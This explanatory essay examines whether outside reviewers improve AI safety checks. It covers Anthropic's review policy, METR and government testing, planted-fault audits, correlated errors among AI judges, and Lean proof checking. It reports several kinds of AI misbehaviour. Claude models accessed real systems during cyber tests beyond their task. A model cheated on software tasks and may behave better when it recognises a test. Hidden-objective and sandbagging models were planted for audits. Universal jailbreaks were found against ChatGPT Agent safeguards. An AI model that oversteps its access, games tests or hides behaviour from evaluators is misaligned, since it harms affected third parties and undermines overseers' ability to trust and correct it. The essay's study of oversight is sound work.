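Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, non-profits that test AI models. Like Germany's review engineers, they know the work well and could gain from wider demand for it.

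### What has Anthropic promised?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the catastrophic risks from its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. An outside review is compulsory only if the report meets two conditions:

- It covers a model that Anthropic judges able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automated research.
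- The public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important.

The second condition makes some sense, because anyone can criticise a report that hides nothing important. But the public can't question Anthropic's staff about the report, as an official reviewer can.

The first condition leaves out other dangers. A model that could replace a world-leading expert in designing a biological weapon crosses a different threshold in the same policy. Anthropic promises stronger safeguards for such a model, but crossing that threshold doesn't by itself require an outside review.

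Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, can fill this gap by requesting a review of any Risk Report. Anthropic gave the trust this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewer.

Anthropic selects the reviewer after consulting the board. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Close personal relationships with Anthropic staff also disqualify a reviewer. These rules resemble Denmark's ban on financial connections between designer and checker, though Anthropic, like a British bridge designer, still proposes its own checker.

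The reviewer sees almost everything in the Risk Report. Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and may not remove information merely because it is sensitive. Anthropic asks the reviewer to respond publicly within 30 days, covering the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the public redactions are reasonable. Reviewers must keep confidential details secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

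However, the reviewer can't stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then send the approved report to the board and the trust, and the outside reviewer gets it within a week. The review may therefore arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes to finish outside reviews before the board's review in future. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

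A British highway authority would settle the check on a bridge before construction began. Anthropic's Risk Reports are more like regular inspections of a bridge that is already open. They mostly cover models already in use, and Anthropic doesn't publish one for each release.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay. Because Anthropic imposed the pause itself, it can presumably also lift it without an outsider's consent.

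The policy recommends a stricter system for the whole industry, in which third parties would decide whether each developer's safety case was adequate. Anthropic says it can't commit to all its industry-wide recommendations alone, because less careful competitors might then set the pace of AI development. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation whose staff also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, welcomes the added transparency of the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

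### OpenAI and Google leave more to their own judgement

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no fixed trigger for an outside review. OpenAI works with third parties if it decides that a release deserves deeper testing and suitable testers are available. It may also ask them to attack its safeguards, particularly for models above its "High" capability threshold. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A committee of the board can overrule the leaders, but the outside testers can't.

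The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise never requires an outsider to review a model. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google's own governance bodies decide whether the case for releasing it is good enough.

All three companies have signed the EU's code, which may require more outside testing than their own frameworks do. California can penalise developers that break their own frameworks, but skipping outside testing would rarely break a framework that promises it only when the developer sees fit.

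### Who tested the latest models?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

METR tested how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research before the release. The results are also relevant to the model underneath Fable, but they provide little evidence about whether Fable's safeguards work. METR (2026) accessed the model through an API, a connection for sending it tasks and receiving its answers. Anthropic also completed a questionnaire and let METR interview a researcher.

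METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and are of an early snapshot of the model. If Anthropic kept training it after that, the released version may behave differently. An AAL-2 auditor would have to confirm that the tested and released models match.

METR had more access to Mythos 5.1 in September than to Mythos 5 in June. For Mythos 5, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The tasks weren't hard enough to show the limit of what the model could do. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of API access and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview.

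METR based its September assessment mainly on this company information and supplemented it with its own tests. That may be the sensible way to use ten days, since nobody could properly repeat 212 benchmarks in that time. But an error in Anthropic's scores could carry over directly into METR's conclusions.

METR was not paid for the September and November tests. It wrote the first draft of each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Working unpaid removes one reason to please the company, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to test the next model.

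METR had much deeper access for a separate review of the August 2026 Risk Report's section on the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published review, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether it mattered to the findings. This serves readers better than a right to edit, because METR can tell them when something important is missing.

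Other outside organisations test models for different risks. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

OpenAI has used outside testers too. METR's 2025 analysis of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considered what OpenAI had told it privately about the models OpenAI expected to build next. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, itself by simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counting signs of misbehaviour. Because the tasks are internal, an outsider would need OpenAI's help to repeat the test.

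Google gave the UK institute early access to Gemini 3 in November 2025 and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other firms. In December, before Gemini 4 was released, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that Google DeepMind had published less about such arrangements than OpenAI and Anthropic had.

On the scale from self-check to third-party check, these arrangements compare as follows. The AALs are approximate:

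| Check | Tier | Main limit on its independence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra | Self-check, or internal independent check if the testers didn't help build the model | The company designed, ran and reported the test |
| Anthropic staff's feedback on a draft Risk Report | Internal independent check, if they didn't help prepare the report | The reviewers and authors share an employer |
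| METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Third-party check, about AAL-1 | METR relied on company information, and Anthropic could edit the summaries |
| METR's review of the Risk Report section | Third-party check, with more access than AAL-1 | Anthropic controlled access and could redact the result |
| The UK institute's cyber tests of Claude Opus 5 | Third-party check by a public body | The institute needs the developer's cooperation |
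| OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other's models in 2025 | Third-party check | Each tester knew that the other would be testing its own models |

The companies might go easy on each other, like two Canadian departments reviewing each other's systems. But they also have a reason to be harsh because they are competitors, so the direction of any bias is harder to guess.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment, which covers Claude models. Claude is a different reader from the staff who wrote the report, but it is hardly independent of Anthropic or of the models being assessed.

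### Secrecy and speed

Anthropic gives four main reasons for keeping parts of its Risk Reports from the public: legal duties, trade secrets, privacy and the risk that someone could use the information to cause harm. Similar concerns apply to auditors' access. Each additional person with access to a model's internal files is someone a thief could bribe or hack. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

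Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already let outsiders examine valuable secrets. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on monitored computers, and different people can see different parts of the system. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", who can read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Auditors can also test a model in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that keeps each side from seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

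Auditors also need to keep their tests secret. If a developer sees the questions, it can train its next model on them, which would make that model's score meaningless. The paper proposes that developers promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's tests without permission.

Speed may be the harder problem. METR published its summaries for Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November, at intervals of twelve and ten weeks. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so if it covered only one model, a newer one could be out before the audit was finished. Delaying every release until its audit was complete would be costly, particularly for a minor update, and small companies might abandon a product.

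The paper proposes checking some things more often than others. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a shorter review, and software would monitor for small changes in between. If a change undermined an audit's assumptions, as tightening the rods on the Florida bridge would have, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had checked again.

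Auditors and developers will still disagree about some requests for access, and Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle these disputes quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records. Secrecy would then hurt the developer, but only if someone important to it, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, reads the audit and acts on it.

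## Do outside evaluators find faults that AI developers miss?

Outside evaluators have found serious weaknesses in AI safeguards that developers had already tested, and mistakes in the evidence behind safety reports, though they have usually agreed with the developer's overall conclusion. The published cases are good evidence that a second review by capable people is worthwhile, but weak evidence that the reviewers need to work for someone other than the developer.

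### Government testers and the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. Before the release, the company had sixteen people with relevant PhDs try to get help with biological weapons from it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), they made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided its rules allowed the content.

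The UK AI Security Institute attacked the same kind of safeguard over four rounds while OpenAI patched the system. The institute found seven universal attacks, methods that work for many different forbidden requests. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it published the system card.

The institute had a lot of help. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), OpenAI explains that it let the testers read the reasoning of its monitoring models and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two sides met about once a week. Real attackers would have had none of this help, so some of the weaknesses would have been much harder for them to find.

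The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two security flaws in OpenAI's AI agent after its release. A skilled attacker could have combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

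Anthropic had a similar experience with the programs that screen its models' conversations for dangerous requests. Two government bodies, US CAISI and UK AISI, tested several versions before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of weakness they found. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard's structure in response to one of them, because patching that single attack would have left the safeguard open to similar ones.

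These accounts all come from the developers, who published the two about government testing on the same day to show that the collaborations worked. They had little reason to describe testing that found nothing. Neither company said how many of the weaknesses its own staff already knew about.

### Checking the argument in a safety report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports, mostly by checking whether the evidence supports the conclusions. One report covered the risk that sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the unredacted text and a draft review by its own staff, and answered more than two dozen questions. The review took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March.

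METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it listed examples of minor misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's software tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. METR also worried that the model could recognise Anthropic's tests as tests and behave better in them.

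Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR treated this as evidence of safety and said it would have been less confident without it. A reviewer who has to approve a model before release doesn't have that evidence, and may need much more evidence from the developer to reach the same conclusion.

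An earlier review followed the same pattern. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) began with 6 significant and 17 minor objections and ended with 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those remaining were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original objections than the totals suggest. METR again agreed that the risk was low.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

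The clearest example of an error in a safety report is a very small one, in Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. The argument relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

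In its March review, METR criticised the follow-up but accepted that all five had changed their answers. It looked at the survey again in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This time Anthropic gave it more details, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct count was fifteen people who thought it unlikely and one missing answer.

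METR repeated the developer's mistake in its first review, although it was a separate organisation and had asked many questions. It found the mistake once it had better information about what the employees had said.

The wording of the survey was a bigger problem. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "less than 50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. Employees also read in the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of ability. METR thought this could have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

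METR (2026) said in the original version of this review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and months of public use suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any important field. It expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey. Nobody had to withdraw the model, but a future reader who took "none of the 16" as strong evidence would have been misled.

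The review of Anthropic's August 2026 report produced a more important disagreement. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters even if no catastrophe follows, because the threshold exists to make people act early.

### Incidents during testing

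Outside testers can also see a model do something nobody asked it to do. The UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it usually did in such tests, and the normal safeguards against hacking were off.

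The institute published its report on 4 August 2026. Five days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during other tests, so it already knew about this kind of behaviour. The institute added evidence that a newer model behaved this way in roughly one run in five. Afterwards, the institute stopped connecting models to the internet by default in these tests, and Anthropic investigated the runs in detail.

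A behaviour that appears in a fifth of runs is easy to find. If it appears in a share p of runs, a tester who does n separate runs misses it completely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in one run in a hundred, a tester who does 43 runs has about a 65% chance of missing it, and would need roughly 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An outside test that finds nothing can therefore mean that the model is safe or that the test was too short.

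Anthropic found its three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models had done. The search missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the missing set of transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

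Anthropic found this before handing over the files, so METR can hardly take credit for noticing it, but Anthropic might not have found it without the coming review. People may take less care when somebody else will check their work, as we saw earlier. Here the review seems to have made Anthropic more careful, perhaps because it had to collect everything in one place for a reader who would ask questions.

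An outside evaluation partner also helped cause the problem, because it built the tests in which all four incidents happened. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Hiring more evaluators means more people can make such mistakes, so someone has to check the tests too.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models.

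Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, but some of OpenAI's were too willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI replied that it had already seen similar strengths in its reasoning models and that the weaknesses mostly matched its existing research priorities. OpenAI found Anthropic's less familiar tests useful, including one about whistleblowing.

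Anthropic's evaluation of OpenAI's models is probably the best example of outsiders confirming what a developer knew. However, a developer can easily say it already knew about a problem after reading the results. OpenAI's claim would have been much stronger if it had given a third party a dated list of known problems before Anthropic started. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before publishing the findings, so we can't attribute that model's improvements to the exercise.

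Tests borrowed from another company have drawbacks too. OpenAI designed some of its attacks by watching how people broke its own models, then replayed the same messages to Claude. Claude did well, but a tester who knew Claude might have found weaknesses that these attacks missed. On another test, Claude scored worse than OpenAI's o3 until OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes, after which the two scored about the same. A reader who saw only the uncorrected scores would have blamed Claude for the grader's mistakes.

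### Was it independence?

The tests of ChatGPT Agent allow a rough comparison between two outside evaluators. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the biological safeguards and found three weaknesses that let attacks past some of the defences but not all. The UK institute found seven universal attacks. Both were independent of OpenAI, so independence can't explain the difference. The institute had more inside information and several rounds of testing, but it also started with an older model and earlier safeguards, which may have been easier to break.

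Skill also seems to explain much of CAISI's success in finding the two flaws. Several outside cybersecurity organisations had tried to hijack the product before release, alongside OpenAI's staff, though they may have had a narrower assignment. OpenAI described the flaws CAISI found as new. CAISI's own experts initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but they succeeded in exploiting them by combining conventional hacking with knowledge of AI agents.

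Independence probably matters more for judging a safety report. Anthropic's employees had an obvious reason to hope that a survey would rule out a dangerous ability, while METR had much less reason to care. Even so, an employee not involved in the survey could have noticed that "less than 50%" was a strange lowest option. Anthropic's internal reviewers also examined the report, and METR read a draft of their review before writing its own, so comparing the two lists of objections wouldn't show what METR would have found alone.

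Outsiders can compare companies better than insiders can. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Even a skilled and honest Google employee couldn't have examined the other three companies' models. METR judged that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without anyone's knowledge.

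To separate these explanations, researchers could put known weaknesses into a safeguard and recruit two equally skilled groups of testers, one made up of company employees who hadn't worked on the safeguard and the other of outsiders. Half of each group would get only the public product, and the other half would also get internal documents and the monitors' reasoning. Everyone would have the same amount of time and the same tools.

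Suppose employees found 30% of the weaknesses and outsiders 35% when testing the public product, and 60% and 65% when they had full access. Independence would then add five percentage points and access thirty, so a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on preparing good access for whoever does the test. If independence added thirty points and access five, the developer should hire the outsiders first.

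Anthropic's August 2026 report shows why ordinary reviews can't replace this experiment. METR had extensive unpublished data when it reviewed the section on automated research. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. The two reviews make a promising comparison because the same organisation did both with different access, but they covered different sections, and one section could have contained more mistakes than the other.

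### Faults planted on purpose

A few researchers have planted faults in AI models to see whether auditors could find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective. They could examine the model's inner workings and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model messages.

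Three of the four teams found the fault, a catch rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The team that missed it was the only one with limited access. This fits the idea that access matters a great deal, but with only one such team it could also be a coincidence.

The auditors did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Some methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers had an easier task because they knew which models were sandbagging.

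The researchers did not calculate a catch rate, because there was only one team of auditors and it could not repeat the test once it knew the answers. Using new teams and new models would solve this, but would cost money. A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since an auditor who declares every model dangerous will catch every dangerous one. Measuring false alarms requires including models without a planted fault.

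Both experiments involved models that hide something. Stewart and Melchers planted ordinary mistakes in their wind-load calculations, and the AI cases above include many such mistakes, such as a miscounted survey answer, a faulty grader, and a test accidentally connected to the internet. Researchers could put similar errors into a realistic safety report and give copies to internal and outside reviewers. This would cost less than training deceptive models and would test the kind of work that METR does most often for Anthropic.

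### Estimating what everybody missed

There is also a way to estimate a catch rate without planting anything, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams of testers can do the same with weaknesses. If the company's team finds A weaknesses, the outsiders find B, and both find the same M, the estimated total is

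N = A × B / M

Suppose the company finds 20 faults, the outsiders find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The company found 10 of the outsiders' 15 faults, so its estimated catch rate is 67%. If its 20 faults are 67% of the total, the estimated total is 30. The two teams found 25 between them, so about five remain unfound.

This estimate only works if the teams search separately. Anthropic gave the government testers a list of weaknesses it already knew about, which is sensible if the aim is to find new ones but makes the overlap useless for this calculation. The estimate is also too low if both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones, because their overlap is then too large. Each team then appears to have found a larger share of the weaknesses than it did. The result is best treated as a minimum for the number of weaknesses.

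Structural engineering also lacks a basic comparison of checks by colleagues with checks by outside firms. AI researchers could run such a comparison more easily. They can give identical copies of a model to fifty teams at once, while fifty engineering firms would each need days of expensive work to check one bridge. AI developers also sometimes learn within weeks that a tester missed something, whereas a weak joint can stay hidden for decades.

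Unlike a set of bridge calculations, which contains a definite number of mistakes, a safeguard may have no definite number of weaknesses, because someone can always try another wording. It may be more useful to measure how much work a skilled team needs to break in. The UK institute reported something close to this for OpenAI. By the end of their collaboration, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. Makers of safes have long used this kind of measure. A safe with a common American rating, TL-30, has to resist an expert with tools for thirty minutes.

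## Can a machine be the independent checker?

Many checks on AI systems are already too large for people to do by hand. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for hacking incidents, and one person reading a transcript a minute, day and night, would need more than 900 years to read them all. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls human review of thousands of test cases across several models untenable because of the cost and time. Researchers therefore often use one AI model, called a judge, to grade another's answers.

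An AI judge costs little to run, and it can come from a different company than the model it grades. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so two companies' models may make the same mistakes.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using their answers on a public leaderboard. Simple agreement would have been misleading. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, removes this chance agreement:

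CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

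They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

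*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. That baseline is rather low, because some wrong options look right to nearly everybody. Pairs from the same developer agreed about 2 percentage points more often on Helm, and 7 points more often on a larger leaderboard with 349 models. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers.

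These models are now old, but the pattern holds for much newer ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in 400 pairs. The three judges were right 91 to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as judges with unrelated errors would. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

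Changing the developer made almost no difference in this test. When Hossain and colleagues added three of Google's Gemini models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different developers and 0.40 between the Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight one.

Other tasks give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Single estimates from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them contained about as much information as 1.65 independent estimates. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event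 makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the correlation among human forecasters is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

Errors in the answer key could account for part of the correlation. When the key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. If 4% of the key's answers were wrong and each judge appeared to be 92% accurate, judges whose real mistakes were unrelated would still show an error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation barely moved, but they did this with the small judges, which make so many real mistakes that a few bad labels hardly matter. A faulty key would also hide some of the benefit of changing developers, because it makes every pair of accurate judges look alike.

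### What a second model adds

Suppose a frontier judge makes 1,000 decisions and gets 80 wrong. Another model makes the same decisions separately, and a person examines every case where the two disagree. If the judges have error rates N₁ and N₂ and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of cases that both get wrong is

N₁N₂ + r × √(N₁(1 − N₁) × N₂(1 − N₂))

For two equally accurate judges, this amounts to the nuclear handbook's dependence formula, with r as the degree of dependence, so 0.56 is slightly worse than "high". With the correlations and accuracies that Hossain and colleagues measured, the second judge adds the following:

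| Second judge | Errors exposed, out of 80 | Correct decisions disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with unrelated errors | 74 | 74 |
| Another frontier model, r = 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| A small open-weight model that is right 66% of the time, r = 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

A second frontier model exposes fewer than half of the errors that an unrelated judge would. The small model is much worse at the task but exposes more errors than the frontier model. However, using it means a person has to examine 348 cases instead of 64. The extra work could be worthwhile if each missed error might lead to deaths, but probably not if the judges are grading customer service chats.

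Taking a vote helps even less. The majority of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, while a single judge was right about 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues advise measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on a panel of judges. If the judges are accurate, the set can't be very small. A judge that is right 92% of the time makes only about eight errors in 100 examples, too few to tell whether another judge repeats 40% or 80% of them.

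### Can a model check its own work?

Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight favoured their own answers, including some whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest.

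A model that gives the wrong dose in its answer will probably also prefer that dose when it judges, so it can favor its own answers without anything like vanity. Revealing the names even weakened the effect slightly. The cause hardly matters to someone who wants an independent check, because the wrong dose gets through either way.

Researchers disagree about how large this self-preference is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of it to measurement error. Judges that can't tell which answer is better choose erratically, and earlier studies counted some of those choices as favouritism. The paper repeated four well-known studies with a comparison group in which the judge's own answer didn't appear. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, though some bias remained. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found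 no strong sign that frontier judges went easier on models from their own families.

Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for the medical result. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own in the middle on average, which would lower them if they were among the best and raise them if they were among the worst. In the medical test, all eight models moved their own answers up.

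*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested something closer to a checker's job, because it used only answers already known to be wrong. Six models checked their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. They were not told which model had written each answer and had no record of producing it. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the analysis adjusted for some checkers being more lenient and some errors being harder for any model to spot.

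*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a check improves the final answers. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Across nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model from another family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

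One reason may be that newer models already check themselves while they work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, but in 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. An additional self-check then catches few further errors, as in the simulated beam designs, where the remaining errors were the plausible ones.

These results favour a checker from another model family more than those of Hossain and colleagues do, but the two studies used different tasks and models. Lu and colleagues had open models with up to 72 billion parameters check solutions to problems with definite answers, while Hossain and colleagues had frontier models choose between two responses. A developer would have to test another company's model on the actual task to know whether it would help.

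A model can also miss its own errors simply because they are subtle. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked difficult mathematics step by step. Gemini had the most trouble finding errors in its own work, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors. Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step as correct, whichever model had written it, so using it to check another company's model would have added very little.

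The same model can still be a useful checker if it has something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to provide this. The checker can compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they differ. It can focus on one claim, look up the source or repeat the calculation. People can also give it a list of things to check, including requirements that every attempt overlooked. Similarly, a nurse checking the work of a colleague from the same ward can work out the answer afresh instead of seeing the colleague's answer first.

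### A proof checker tests every step

Unlike a judge model, which makes a judgment about an answer, a proof checker applies fixed rules, so it doesn't need to be more capable than the proof's author or trained on different text.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

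Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results under one of a fixed set of rules. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't, however convincing it sounds. It uses no information about the author's reputation or employer, or about how the proof was found. Checking the proof took a very large number of simple operations but, unlike finding it, required no new ideas.

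The kernel is a program and can have bugs, so mathematicians also use checkers that other people have written in other programming languages. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that two of these checkers accepted the full proof, nanoda after 28 minutes on a large computer and con-leche after just over three minutes. He also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the possibility that it assumed the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom.

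### When two proof checkers were wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it got through because of two unrelated bugs. The kernel did not inspect one part of the proof, and the old nanoda inspected that part but accepted something invalid in it. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

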